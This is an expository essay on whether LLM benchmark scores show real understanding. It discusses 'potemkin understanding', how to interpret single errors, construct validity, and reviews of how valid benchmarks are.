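A student who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They start from the question of why a short exam is enough to test a person. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and F_h the set of all the interpretations that people actually hold, including mistaken ones. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that

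if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Only a person who has understood the concept can answer all the keystone questions correctly. These questions work because people misunderstand concepts in relatively few, orderly ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

A language model may have interpretations that no person holds, so it could answer the keystone questions and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that hid the absence of real ones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the definitions were right 94.2% of the time. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly:

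| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for the first task is double the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would give a rate of 1. The models were therefore better at judging examples than at producing them, even though the published rate is higher for judging.

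The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them separately which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2%. This suggests that some models apply different ideas of a concept on different occasions, rather than one consistent but mistaken idea.

Several objections weaken the conclusion that these models didn't understand the concepts. By the formal definition, a model has potemkin understanding if it defines a concept correctly and then gives a single wrong answer, just as a single wrong label was enough for a false structure. By that standard, a person who defines a sonnet correctly and then writes a bad line also has potemkin understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes which people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they support this with examples instead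 of human scores.

A definition may also be a poor keystone, even for people. The researchers acknowledge that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until we see him apply it. They therefore added questions about examples to the keystone, and found that models that passed this longer test did only modestly better afterwards. But a model counted as having understood only if it then answered all ten further questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would do this only 35% of the time.

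The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The argument about keystones still applies to any model whose mistakes differ from ours.

### What one wrong answer means

If human misunderstandings are few and systematic, one revealing mistake can refute the claim that a person understands something. A student who writes a haiku with eight syllables in the middle line, and insists it is correct, doesn't know what a haiku is. It is much less clear that one mistake can refute the same claim about a model.

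Freeborn observes that people take language models' success at hard tasks as a sign that they understand, and their failure at easy tasks as a sign that they don't. He suggests that their understanding is real but fractured, made up of many pieces that are each reliable only in a limited area. On this view, a failure shows a gap between the pieces, and successes elsewhere still count as evidence of understanding. Zimmerman and colleagues similarly argue that a model may represent a rule even if it doesn't always follow it.

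A defender could explain away any failure as a gap, and then no result would count against the claim that a model understands. One solution is to state the claim with a range of problems and an error rate. If the claim is that a model solves 99% of school problems that contain an irrelevant clause, one failure in 100 problems doesn't refute it. Five failures would be strong evidence against it, because a model that good would fail five or more times in only about 0.3% of such tests. We treat people somewhat like this when we don't take one mistake as proof that an accountant can't add.

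The same difference affects how much a good exam result tells us. Examiners don't test what they can take for granted in a human candidate. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle. A person who knew the method could use a calculator for larger numbers, but Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that a model's success on these problems doesn't predict how it will do with them.

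People who defend using human tests can reply that a score still predicts performance on more questions of the same kind, which Mancoridis and colleagues accept. This is enough if people only want the model to answer such questions. A correct answer to one of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems is useful to a physicist whether or not the model's mistakes resemble hers. The assumption about human mistakes matters when somebody uses the score to predict how the model will do at something else.

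### A claim supported by many predictions

Psychologists have long faced this problem with traits such as intelligence, which they can't observe directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard account of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They proposed testing a claim about such a trait through a network of predictions that connect it to things people can observe.

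If GSM8K scores reflect mathematical reasoning, models with high scores should also do well on other mathematics tests, score about as well when the names in the problems change, and make few mistakes when calculating real bills. Their scores shouldn't depend much on the required answer format. Each successful prediction supports the claim, but no single test can establish it.

When a prediction about a model fails, researchers have to work out which assumption behind it is wrong. A model that subtracts kiwis from a total when the question merely remarks that they are small may not be reasoning about the question. But the theory that a good reasoner would ignore the remark may also be mistaken, or the question may be badly worded. The dispute over GSM-Symbolic is largely about which of these explanations is right.

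This is close to calling the claim a postulate, except that physicists agree on what "the speed of light" means and how to measure it. People who say that a model has mathematical ability first have to decide what the claim predicts. As Branford and Kraft explain, a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human thinking. The same score could be good evidence for the engineer's question but poor evidence for the scientist's.

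Benchmark designers often skip this step. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

- 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Adding the benchmarks with no definition brings the total to about 59%.
- 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
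- 32.4% compared the models with people.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Branford and Kraft conclude from this review that many benchmarks are largely useless. This overstates the evidence, because the review recorded only what the papers reported. A benchmark can measure the right thing even if its designers never tried to show that it does, though its users then have little reason to rely on it.

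Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to measure the problem. Psychologists often use *latent factor models*, which use a few hidden abilities to explain why people who do well on one test also do well on others. Applied to language models, this method mostly picks up differences in model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything, which looks like the product of one general ability. Computer scientists have a rival method based on *scaling laws*, which predict performance from a model's size, but it doesn't account for errors in the tests and so fits their quirks too closely.

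Kearns combines the psychologists' method with the scaling-law method. In his model, a language model's size affects a set of abilities, which determine its scores, apart from some measurement error. He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of openly available models. It explained the scores more simply than the psychologists' method and was better than the scaling-law method at predicting scores on tests left out of the fitting.

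Predicting new scores is the kind of support that Cronbach and Meehl asked for, but these predictions connect benchmarks only with other benchmarks. To find out whether a high mathematics score means that a model can reliably prepare tax returns, researchers would also have to check returns it has prepared.
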